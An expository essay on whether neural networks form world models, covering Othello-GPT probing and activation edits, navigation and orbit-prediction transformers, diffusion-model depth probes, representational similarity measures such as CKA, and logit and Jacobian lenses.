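Researchers often say that a network with such states has a world model, but they use the term in different ways. In Millière and Buckner's minimal sense, a world model is a representation that preserves the structure of something in the system's environment and affects the system's behavior. A rough sketch of a neighborhood's streets is a world model in this sense when a visitor uses it to find the way around.

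A stronger sense of mirroring also requires global coherence, meaning that the representation must satisfy the constraints of the whole domain, including which situations are the same. For example, if two routes lead to the same corner, a coherent map puts a visitor who takes either route at the same point.

Another strong sense requires the system to be able to plan with the representation. It must be able to run through possible futures, infer unobserved causes and work out what would happen if things were different. The visitor does this by comparing routes on the sketch before leaving the hotel.

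### Othello-GPT

Much of the debate concerns a small transformer that predicts moves in Othello, a two-player game on an 8×8 board. A legal move traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs change color, so one move can change squares on the other side of the board.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network, Othello-GPT, only on lists of Othello moves. It has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square except the four central ones, which are occupied at the start. The network never receives the rules or a picture of the board, and nothing in its input indicates that C4 is next to B4. The researchers trained one version on about 112,000 championship games and another on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves.

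The synthetic version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for a network with random weights. To test whether the network had memorized games, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and retrained the network without any game that began with it. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still only 0.02%.

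They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates above 20% at every layer, only slightly better than on a network with random weights. Probes with a nonlinear layer had error rates as low as 1.7%, compared with about 25% on the random network, so training had made the board much easier to decode from the network.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained on the wrong labels. The network represents discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes trained on the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right up to 99.6% of the time.

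The change of labels matters so much because working out a disc's color from whether it belongs to the player about to move also requires knowing whose turn it is. Suppose an activation contains *m*, which is +1 for a disc of the player about to move and −1 for a disc of the opponent, and *t*, which is +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black when *m* and *t* have the same sign. A linear probe computes a score *am* + *bt* + *c*. Its scores for the two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2*c*, and so do its scores for the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). So no choice of weights can make both black scores higher than both white scores.

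Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses its internal representation of the board by editing that representation. Suppose a row contains a black disc, a white disc and an empty square, in that order. Black can play on the empty square because this would trap the white disc. If the white disc were black, the move would be illegal unless it trapped a disc in another direction. The researchers changed the network's activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed color, then checked whether the predicted moves matched the legal moves on the new board. If the new board allowed ten moves, they took the network's ten most probable moves and counted as errors both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

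The edits reduced the average number of errors in the predictions, judged against the new board, from 2.68 to 0.12. They worked at least as well on boards that no legal game can reach, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is strong evidence against memorization, since no game in the training data could have led to these boards.

Nanda and colleagues got about the same result by adding a "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at every layer. They could also remove a disc by adding the "empty" direction, which left an average of 0.02 errors. The philosophical paper *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the network to a creature that calls out legal moves in someone else's game and has laid out two kinds of seeds in a grid that matches the board. The edits correspond to swapping one of the seeds, after which the creature calls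 out a different move.

Millière and Buckner regard Othello-GPT as a prime example of a world model in the minimal sense. This seems right. The edits show that later layers use the pattern of discs, including which discs line up, because the right moves after a flip depend on whole rows and diagonals. The evidence for a grid-like layout of the squares is weaker. Li and colleagues found that the probes' vectors for the 64 squares formed a rough grid, but a jumbled grid also appeared for the random network, and no edit tested whether the model uses this layout.

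The result seems to hold for more than one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven models learned the layout of the board and that their learned board features were very similar.

### Whether the board is coherent

Othello-GPT doesn't always need its internal representation of the board to find a legal move. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, the network often computed the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in a game, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler calculation may be enough. Editing the board representation still worked in these positions, with 0.11 errors on average, so the network seems to use both methods.

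The network also seems to have no single procedure for working out the board. A person would update the board after each move, but a game can last 60 moves, and a network with eight layers can't make that many updates one after another. Millière and Buckner cite research from 2024 that describes the network as a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that are often but not always right. For example, one neuron responds when a player has just taken A4 and B4 and C4 already hold discs. It pushes the network toward marking B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's, and later layers correct this when it is wrong. The neuron doesn't apply the rule anywhere else on the board. The researchers couldn't rule out that the network also contains a more compact algorithm.

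Millière and Buckner take this as evidence that Othello-GPT lacks a globally coherent world model. They also cite *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which introduces tests of coherence. In the compression test, two lists of moves lead to the same board, and the model should allow the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the lists lead to different boards, and the model should allow some continuations after one but not the other.

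These tests cover many moves ahead because checking only the next move can fail to reveal that a model has captured none of the game's structure. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. A model that always picks a column at random contains no information about the board, but its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

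On a scale from 0 to 1, the championship version of Othello-GPT scored 0.00 for compression, and it found only 27% of the continuations that should distinguish two boards. The synthetic version scored 0.98 and found practically all of them. When Vafa and colleagues replaced a tenth of each network's moves with random legal ones, the synthetic version still produced legal games 97% of the time, compared with 5% for the championship version.

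The negative result therefore concerns the championship version, whereas the research on heuristics examined a network trained on random legal moves. This suggests that many local rules, each unreliable alone, can together produce a coherent board. The heuristics are evidence against a compact algorithm, but a board can be coherent without one, just as a person who multiplies with a collection of tricks can still get consistent answers.

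### A street map of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues also trained transformers on directions through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as north or east. The starts and destinations came from real taxi rides. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third from random walks.

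The models were good at navigation. For new pairs of places, 97% of the routes from the model trained on shortest paths were the shortest possible. Probes could also usually decode the current intersection from the models' activations. Coherence was another matter:

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
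| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

The figures for legal turns are rounded, and distinction is the share of distinguishing continuations that the model found. The last column shows results when a random legal turn replaced one in ten of the model's own turns. The two models trained on shortest paths usually ended up attempting a turn that didn't exist, whereas a driver with a map would find another way from the new corner.

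The researchers then reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. Their algorithm used real streets whenever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. The resulting map had streets that ran in a different direction from their labels and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others. Isolated errors don't explain this, because when the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one.

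The models trained on shortest paths clearly lack a coherent map. The random-walk model is a less clear case, because it told different intersections apart almost perfectly and handled detours well. The compression test is also strict. The researchers sampled 30 continuations for each pair of routes, and the model failed if any continuation included a turn that it allowed after one route but gave a probability below 1% after the other. When the continuations were only one turn long, the random-walk model scored 100%. It seems to have an approximately correct map with many local inconsistencies.

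It is still unclear whether any of these models has a world model in the minimal sense. The probes can decode location from a model's activations, but nobody changed the location in those activations to see whether the model's next turns would fit the new place.

There is little evidence of planning in either domain. The route-finding model fails after a few detours, which should not happen if it compared routes on an internal map. Millière and Buckner note that there is no evidence that Othello-GPT plays out future moves. The synthetic version did not need to learn this, because it only had to predict random legal moves. In the championship version, many squares that don't affect whether a move is legal still influenced the prediction, which fits with learning good strategy. But a network can learn which moves suit which positions without looking ahead.

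Vafa and colleagues also gave chatbots seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that specified the full arrangement but scored only 0.21 for compression, because it often treated two sets of clues differently when they meant the same thing. The test is worth repeating, since current models are much more capable.

### Orbits and forces

A system can also mirror one structure in its domain and miss another. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained this by a force,

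*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *G* is a constant, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and *r* is the distance between them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits would get from Kepler to Newton.

Researchers trained a model on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were nearly perfect, with an *R*² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict forces, reasoning that a model that already represented Newton's mechanics would learn this from a few examples. Its force predictions were poor. The researchers also had a program search for the formula that best described the predicted forces, and it found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)),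 which doesn't depend on distance. When the program searched the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on Othello. They fine-tuned models on small invented tasks whose answers depended only on the board, and checked whether the models treated identical boards alike and different boards differently. A transformer trained on Othello was no better at treating identical boards alike than one that started from random weights (0.70 against 0.71), and was worse at treating different boards differently (0.62 against 0.84). Models tended to group boards that allowed the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned models to output the whole board, the models often made mistakes but still produced boards that allowed exactly the right moves.

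This result is compatible with the success of the edits to Othello-GPT. The edits show what a network uses for the task it was trained on, while fine-tuning changes the weights and shows what the network can easily learn next. A network could use an internal representation of the board to find legal moves and still not apply it to a new task. This would be a serious limitation for anyone hoping that training on orbits would lead to new physics.

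Liu and colleagues traced the failure with orbits partly to how the model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so neighboring positions started with unrelated embeddings. Even after the model was trained, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the embeddings with an *R*² of only about 0.86. A model without accurate positions can't compute the distances it needs to calculate forces.

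Liu and colleagues instead trained models on the coordinates themselves, with some random noise added so that the models learned to correct small errors. They also varied how many past positions a model could use. Over a short time step Δ*t*, a planet's next position is approximately

*r*(next) = 2*r*(now) − *r*(before) + *a*Δ*t*²

where *r* is now the planet's position and *a* is the acceleration due to gravity. A model that receives only the last two positions has everything it needs except *a*, so it has to compute something equivalent to the force. A model that receives 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

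The probe results matched this reasoning. With two positions, the probes decoded the force with an *R*² of about 0.999 and the dimensions of the ellipse with an *R*² of about 0.9. With 100 positions, the *R*² fell to about 0.9 for the force and rose to about 0.998 for the ellipse. The models with more positions also made better predictions.

So a model that doesn't represent Newton's force may still mirror something real, since the ellipse is as much a fact about the orbit as the force is. Liu and colleagues suspect that only a force-based model would generalize to situations very different from its training data, and the planning sense requires something close to that ability. But they used only probes, so they haven't shown that either kind of model meets even the minimal sense, which requires the model to use the quantities they decoded.

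### Depth in images and physics in videos

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, investigated whether an early version of Stable Diffusion represents which parts of a scene are closer than others, although its training data contained no explicit depth information. They generated images in 15 denoising steps and labelled them with two other networks, one that estimates the depth of each pixel and one that separates the main object from the background. They then trained linear probes to predict these labels from self-attention activations.

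The probes for the main object were scored with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area where the predicted and labeled objects overlap, divided by the sum of their areas. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The probes averaged 0.85 at the last step, while the best result on a network with random weights was 0.30. For depth, the typical error was 0.47, compared with at least 0.95 for the random network.

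Probes could outline the main object as early as the second step, when a person would see almost nothing but noise. In one image of a hotel room, the probes recovered the layout by step 5, while the depth-estimating network failed on the partly denoised picture until step 11. Probes on the network that compresses and decompresses the picture found almost nothing at step 5, so the depth information was probably not simply present in the input.

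Next, Chen and colleagues tried to move the main object. They kept the prompt and starting noise the same, and during the first five steps they changed the activations until the probe's output showed the object in a new position. The median Dice coefficient between this position and the object in the new image was 0.69, compared with 0.46 without the edit. Similar edits to depth reduced the median error from 1.02 to 0.63.

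These results are evidence of a world model of the scene in the minimal sense, though the edits were much less exact than those to Othello-GPT. They are little evidence of coherence, since a coherent model of the hotel room would also have to get its reflections and shadows right, and keep the furniture in place when the room is seen from the door. The scene is also usually imaginary, so the activations mirror the layout of the room in the picture, which needn't match any real room.

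Video generators also have to deal with motion. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on three video diffusion transformers, using a physics simulator to supply the true values of quantities such as direction of motion and gravity. The probes could read an object's direction long before it was apparent in the noisy input. They could also read the strength of gravity precisely, although the input didn't reveal it even without noise, so they were probably not just picking up information from the input. To count as a world model in the minimal sense, the network must also use these quantities to generate the video, which Kneifl and colleagues examine too.

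*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) notes that video models still struggle to extend even simple mechanics beyond the situations in their training data, which is evidence against global coherence. But a model could contain physical information that its videos don't reflect. The study tests this by running the generating process backwards on finished videos until only noise is left, and training probes on the activations along the way to predict whether a video is physically plausible. Videos that break the laws of physics are also rare in training data, so the probe might detect only how unusual a video is. Including videos that are strange but physically possible, such as a piano falling down a well, could help distinguish between these explanations.

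## Whether good performance shows what a model represents

The model that predicted orbits almost perfectly without learning Newton's force shows that a high score is compatible with more than one kind of internal representation. But that score covered only some of what a model could do. Giving the same output for every possible input would be a stricter test of whether two models represent the same things, but even models that pass it can differ, at least in their activations, as a very simple network shows.

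### Same outputs, different activations

A two-layer linear network multiplies an input *x* by a matrix *W*₁ to get a hidden activation *h*, then multiplies *h* by a second matrix *W*₂ to get the output. Let *A* be any invertible matrix, which means that another matrix, *A*⁻¹, undoes its effect. Replace *W*₁ with *AW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*A*⁻¹. The new output is

(*W*₂*A*⁻¹)(*AW*₁)*x* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*

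which is the old output, because *A*⁻¹ and *A* cancel. The hidden activation, however, is now *Ah* instead of *h*.

Suppose the hidden activations are (5, 1) for a robin, (5, −1) for a canary and (1, 1) for an oak. The robin is 2 units from the canary and 4 from the oak. Let *A* divide the first number by 4 and multiply the second by 3. The activations become (1.25, 3), (1.25, −3) and (0.25, 3), so the robin is now 6 units from the canary and 1 from the oak. The second layer reverses this change and then does what it did originally, so no test of the network's outputs could detect the difference.

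Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every solution that a two-layer linear network can have for a given task. For a network that places items in a hierarchy, they chose weights that made the hidden activations, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant, and the network still did the task perfectly. They also changed a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits so that its activations for 1,024 images looked like two elephants, while its answers on the training set stayed the same. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that one can similarly change a language model's final activation and unembedding matrix together without changing its output.

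Whether such networks represent different things depends on what counts as representing. If any information in an activation counts, they clearly can, because one network could have extra hidden units that store the time of day and have no effect on the output. If only information that the network uses counts, the example with the robin is weaker evidence that they do. If a linear probe can read a property from *h*, another linear probe can read it from *Ah*, and the second layer uses it to the same effect. The output never depended on how close the activations for the robin and the canary were, so neither network used that closeness, though a structural theorist might say that only the first network mirrored the kinship of the two birds. The proof mainly gives a reason not to infer content from distances between activations.

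Training also doesn't choose among these solutions at random. Consider a network with one unit in each layer and weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ that must multiply to 1. If random noise with variance *σ*² disturbs each weight, the expected squared error for an input of 1 is about

*σ*²(*w*₁² + *w*₂²)

which is 2*σ*² when both weights are 1, and about 100*σ*² when they are 10 and 0.1. Braun and colleagues prove a general version of this. The linear networks that best withstand noise in their weights all have the same pattern of similarities among their hidden activations, and the task's data determine this pattern. Good performance on new data and resistance to noise in the input don't have this effect. If ordinary training favors small weights, as much research suggests, networks that do the same task may end up more alike than the proof requires.

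### Two networks that draw the same skull

Networks could differ more deeply if they reached the same outputs through different intermediate properties. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) presents such a case. Each network in the paper draws one picture. It takes a pixel's position and distance from the center as input and outputs that pixel's color. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture, so the picture shows everything the network does. Each hidden unit also has a value at every pixel, so researchers can draw its whole behavior as a picture too.

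Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a former website where people bred pictures. A user chose the ones they liked from a set of 15, and the site randomly altered the networks that drew them to make new pictures. Users had no fixed goal and could build on each other's results, so Kumar and colleagues call the search open-ended. One line of pictures led to a skull. The researchers then trained a network with the same layers and units, starting from random weights, until it drew the same skull. They used gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights to reduce a loss.

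The two networks produce skulls that look identical, but their hidden units differ. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and separate units correspond to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units show irregular patches, and the two halves of the skull match only at the output, after 12 layers.

Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight made the mouth taller or shorter and another made the skull wink. Most changes left the skull recognizable and symmetric. In the trained network, changes to single weights distorted the skull in ways with no obvious meaning and usually broke the symmetry. The results were similar for a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the evolved apple network swung the stem from side to side without affecting the rest,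 while weights in the trained one tended to change the stem, body and color together.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* calls the trained network's organization a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes one thing, such as the shape of an eye socket, separately in different places, and entangled because things that should be independent affect each other. The paper compares this to a program full of copied and pasted code, and calls the opposite a unified factored representation.

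The trained network might be just as orderly along directions other than its individual units, so the researchers redrew each layer along its principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most. They found only slightly more order. Varying weights along random directions again distorted the trained skull and preserved the evolved one. Networks with only standard ReLU units were fractured too.

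The comparison is also less fair because Picbreeder's users repeatedly chose among pictures that came from random changes to weights. Their choices favored networks in which such changes gave pleasing results, which the other network's training did not reward. The experiment shows that identical behavior can have very different internal causes, but it does not show that gradient descent is generally worse at finding good ones.

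These networks are also tiny, and each learned a single picture. In a network that had to draw thousands of skulls, it might be more efficient to represent symmetry once. Kumar and colleagues accept that this could happen, and that transformers may behave differently. Their evidence about large models is mostly behavioral. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but was wrong every time when adding three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. They argue that the improvement doesn't show that GPT-4 has one procedure for addition, since the network trained to draw a skull also produced a perfect image despite its fractured representation. That is correct, but it also means that right answers are no evidence of fracture, and GPT-3's three wrong answers are only weak evidence of it.

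Later research has tested the idea on a small transformer. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, train a second network alongside the main one. The second network, an autoencoder, compresses the main network's activations to a few numbers and tries to reconstruct them. In one version, it does this for the pattern that each hidden unit shows across all inputs. The main network then minimizes

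*L* = *L*(task) + *λL*(reconstruction)

so it has to do its task with activations that are easy to compress. With this addition, a network trained by gradient descent drew a nearly identical butterfly, and its hidden units were visibly more regular.

The transformer learned division modulo 97, arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at 97 as weekdays do at seven. Small transformers often solve all their training problems long before they can solve new ones, a delay called grokking. With weight decay, a common technique for keeping weights small, a typical run got at least 99% of its training problems right within 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to do as well on new ones. The fastest version of the new method needed about a twelfth as many steps.

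For tens of thousands of steps, the ordinary transformer scored almost perfectly on its training problems but failed almost all new ones. Regular patterns in its activations were faint early in training and gradually became clearer until it could solve new problems. Encouraging such regularity made the transformer solve new problems much sooner. This result is better evidence that internal organization matters than the skull example, in which the two networks behaved identically. But the experiment used a two-layer transformer on a task with fewer than 10,000 possible problems. The other follow-ups that Sheppard and colleagues describe used small networks that draw pictures, so we still don't know how fractured large language models are.

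### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that as models improve, their representations become more alike. It proposes that networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and a good enough model of either would represent the same world that produced them.

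Huh and colleagues accept that two networks could produce the same outputs from their training data using different representations, but they give three reasons to expect convergence. First, fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Second, if there is a best representation, larger networks are more likely to find it. Third, networks tend toward simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues think this tendency is stronger in larger networks. The skull networks are not a counterexample, because each was small and had only one task.

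They also describe an idealized world in which convergence would be exact. The world is a series of events, and each kind of data records every event without losing anything. A model learns to tell which observations tend to occur together, by giving them vectors with a large dot product. For observations *a* and *b*, the best dot product is, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

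log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))]

If dogs appear in 10% of scenes, leashes in 5% and both in 4%, their pointwise mutual information is log(0.04/0.005) = log 8, or about 2.1. If every dog in the world produces exactly one dog picture and one "dog" in the text, the probabilities are the same in the pictures and the text, so a vision model and a language model would learn the same dot products.

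Huh and colleagues measured convergence in real models using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten other images with the most similar activations in a vision model. They did the same for its caption in a language model, then counted how many of the ten images had their captions on the second list. If two did, the score for that image is 0.2. The average over all images is the mutual nearest-neighbor score, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0.01 for unrelated models.

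Language models that predicted text better had higher similarity scores with vision models, although they had learned only from text. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, the ones that did well on more tasks were also more similar to each other. The highest score between a language model and a vision model was only 0.16, which is far above chance but means that more than eight in ten neighbors differed. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this mismatch is noise or a real difference.

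*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) acknowledges that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech" and that no description captures everything about a solar eclipse. Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, so the condition that makes convergence exact doesn't hold. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves a related theorem, that separately trained models learn the same representation up to a rotation. Its main conditions are that both kinds of data show the same world and that the training pairs relate the same states of it. Ordinary language models don't learn from such pairs, which may be why they only partly match vision models.

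### How to compare two sets of activations

The size of the agreement depends on how researchers measure it. One of the most common measures is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Let *X* be a table with one row for each input and one column for each number in the first network's activations, and let *Y* be the same for the second network. After subtracting each column's average, linear CKA is

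CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. An equivalent method is to make a table for each network of the dot products between all pairs of inputs, and take the cosine of the angle between the two tables. A score of 1 means that the tables match up to a constant factor.

Rotating or reflecting the activation space, which includes reordering the units, does not change CKA. Neither does shifting all activations equally or changing their overall scale. Stretching some directions more than others can change it. The networks with the robin, canary and oak have identical outputs, but the CKA between their activations is only 0.48.

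A measure that ignored every invertible linear change would give those networks a perfect score. But it would also give a perfect score to almost any two networks whose activations have at least as many numbers as there are test inputs, just as a linear map could send 1,000 cities to random coordinates. CKA's compromise has worked well in practice. According to *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), CKA can match corresponding layers of networks that differ only in their random starting weights, which several earlier measures failed to do.

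Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares two networks by measuring how similar every pair of inputs is within each network, then correlating the two sets of similarities. Braun and colleagues used simulations to test both RSA and a method that predicts one network's activations from another's. The results depended more on which kind of solution the networks had than on whether they computed the same function. A high or low score therefore doesn't establish whether two networks do the same thing.

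### Correcting the scores

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can have higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they represent. One reason is the width of their activations. If two networks' activations are unrelated random numbers, the expected CKA score is roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*), where *d* is the width and *n* is the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs and a width of 1,024, the score is about 0.5. Depth also matters, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best match is more likely to be high by chance.

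Their correction is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the images, recompute the score many times and find the threshold *τ* that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is

*s*(corrected) = (*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*)

or 0 if *s* is below the threshold. A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. When the reported score is the best over all pairs of layers, they also take the best pair after each shuffle.

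Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 images. Before the correction, CKA correlated with the language model's ability at 0.86. Afterward the correlation was 0.45, and they found no systematic increase with model size. The correlation for the nearest-neighbor score stayed near 0.85. They propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models are converging on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

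Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubt even this in *Back into Plato's Cave*. An image's ten nearest neighbors among 1,024 images are the nearest 1%, and two models may agree on them only because nothing closer is available. In a small collection, any other picture of a car may count as a neighbor of a car picture. In a collection of millions, the vision model's nearest neighbor may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make.

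Koepke and colleagues kept the original images as queries and searched for neighbors in larger collections. The score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that this drop is at least partly an effect of scale, because ten neighbors are a much smaller share of a larger collection. Koepke and colleagues agree that a larger collection makes the test stricter, and the score stayed about the same when they instead compared the nearest 1% of each collection. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the stricter test. So two models can match on fine distinctions, but a vision model and a language model mostly don't.

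Longer captions reduce the difference only up to a point. On photographs from the ImageNet collection, agreement between vision and language stopped improving once captions had 100 to 250 words. RSA stayed at 51–58% of the level that two vision models reach, while CKA reached 83–92%. When Koepke and colleagues applied RSA only within categories, where the distinctions should be finest, it unexpectedly reached 77–85%. This doesn't fully fit their view that the models share coarse structure and differ in the details.

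They also found that the trend has partly continued in newer language models when they measure ability by text prediction or common sense, but not when they use tests of reasoning and knowledge. Newer models keep improving on those tests without becoming more similar to vision models.

Corrections can also raise the estimate of agreement. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) treats captions as noisy measurements of a scene. Noise weakens correlations, so a low score may partly reflect poor captions. Correcting for this changed the ranking of models and the interpretation of trends with model size.

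The evidence supports a modest version of the Platonic hypothesis. Vision and language models trained separately agree on broad categories much more than chance would predict, but they show little sign of converging on one representation. The agreement could also come from human habits of classification rather than from reality itself, since people choose what to photograph and what to write about.

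### Simple properties dominate the measurements

Even an accurate similarity score may provide little information about much of what a network computes. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to compute several properties of an input that were independent and equally important to the task. They learned the simple and complex properties equally well, but the simple ones accounted for more of the variation in the networks' activations.

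This happens partly because networks tend to learn simple properties first, and the properties they learn first end up more prominent. Making a property more common in the training data also makes it more prominent. *Representation biases* (2025) explains that the difference also arises because networks encode complex properties in different patterns, some of which a linear analysis misses. Allowing for these patterns removes part of the difference.

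An invented example shows how much this can distort a comparison. Suppose a simple property *s* and a complex property *c* are independent, and each is +1 or −1. Network 1 has the activation (3*s*, *c*), so *s* accounts for 90% of the variance, but later layers rely equally on both numbers. Network 2 computes a different complex property, *e*, and has the activation (3*s*, *e*). The CKA between Networks 1 and 2 is 81/82, or about 0.99. Network 3 computes the same two properties as Network 1 but at equal strength, with the activation (*s*, *c*). Its CKA with Network 1 is only 0.78. Network 1 therefore scores as more similar to Network 2, which computes a different complex property, than to Network 3, which computes the same two properties.

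Principal component analysis has the same weakness, since a researcher who keeps only the main direction of variation would lose *c* entirely. This weakness may also affect the comparison of vision and language models. Koepke and colleagues found that three directions accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA, and that agreement on RSA fell from 0.75 to 0.55 as they added the remaining directions. Each model organized the remaining directions consistently, so they weren't noise.

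A probe trained on *c* would distinguish Network 1 from Network 2, and changing the second number in each would show that their outputs depend on different properties. But a researcher would have to think of *c* before running either test.

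## Translating internal states into words

Several newer methods turn an activation into text, which could reveal contents that nobody thought to probe for. How much to trust the text depends on how the method produces it and how much of an activation words can express.

### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

A model's unembedding matrix normally turns its last activation into token scores (logits). The logit lens applies this matrix to an activation from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. Researchers read the highest-scoring tokens as a rough description of that activation.

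The logit lens works fairly well in late layers, because the model makes only a few more additions to the residual stream before the output. Earlier layers are harder to read. In an example from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a model had to work out that a question was about Mars and answer "red". The logit lens found "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but in layers before about 58% of the model's depth it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

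One explanation is that earlier layers store the same content along different directions from the final layer. Suppose that activations are pairs of numbers, a middle layer stores "Mars" in the first number, and the unembedding matrix reads "Mars" from the second. The logit lens then gives the activation (3, 0) a score of 0 for "Mars", although the concept is strongly present.

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues developed, corrects for this by measuring what later layers do with a small change. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each number in the final activation changes for a tiny change in each number of an earlier one. The lens uses an average Jacobian for each layer:

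*J* = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*t*)

Here *h*(*t*) is the activation at token *t* in the layer under study, and *h*(final, *t*′) is the final activation at the same token or a later one. The average covers such pairs of tokens in 1,000 prompts that resemble training text. In the example with two numbers, *J* would move the first number into the second place, so *Jh* would be (0, 3) and "Mars" would score 3. The full calculation is

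lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*Jh*))

where *W* is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's usual rescaling. This ranks the whole vocabulary, and researchers look mainly at the words near the top. If *J* leaves *h* unchanged, the formula is the logit lens.

Averaging over many prompts separates a concept from its use in one context. In a question about legs, a small push toward "spider" might make "eight" more likely, but across most texts it mainly makes the word "spider" more likely. Including the effect on later tokens also helps. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*. After the words "Michael Jordan", a model already retrieves "basketball", which is unlikely to be the next word but may well come up later.

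Researchers can also train a map from each layer to the model's final prediction, called the tuned lens. In the Mars example, the tuned lens ranked "red" first from about 38% of the way through, ahead of the step that led to it. Of the three lenses, the tuned lens predicted the model's output best and the Jacobian lens worst, but the Jacobian lens was best at finding intermediate steps that the researchers knew the model had to compute. Ranking the lenses by how well they predict the output would therefore have favored the wrong one for finding these steps.

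The Jacobian lens gives every token a direction at each layer, its J-lens vector. The "Texas" and "California" directions that Zahedi and colleagues found in Gemma are of this kind. Researchers can use two such vectors, *v*(1) and *v*(2), to swap one concept for another. They calculate how much of each vector the activation contains, *c*(1) and *c*(2), and exchange the two amounts:

*h*(new) = *h* + (*c*(1) − *c*(2)) (*v*(2) − *v*(1))

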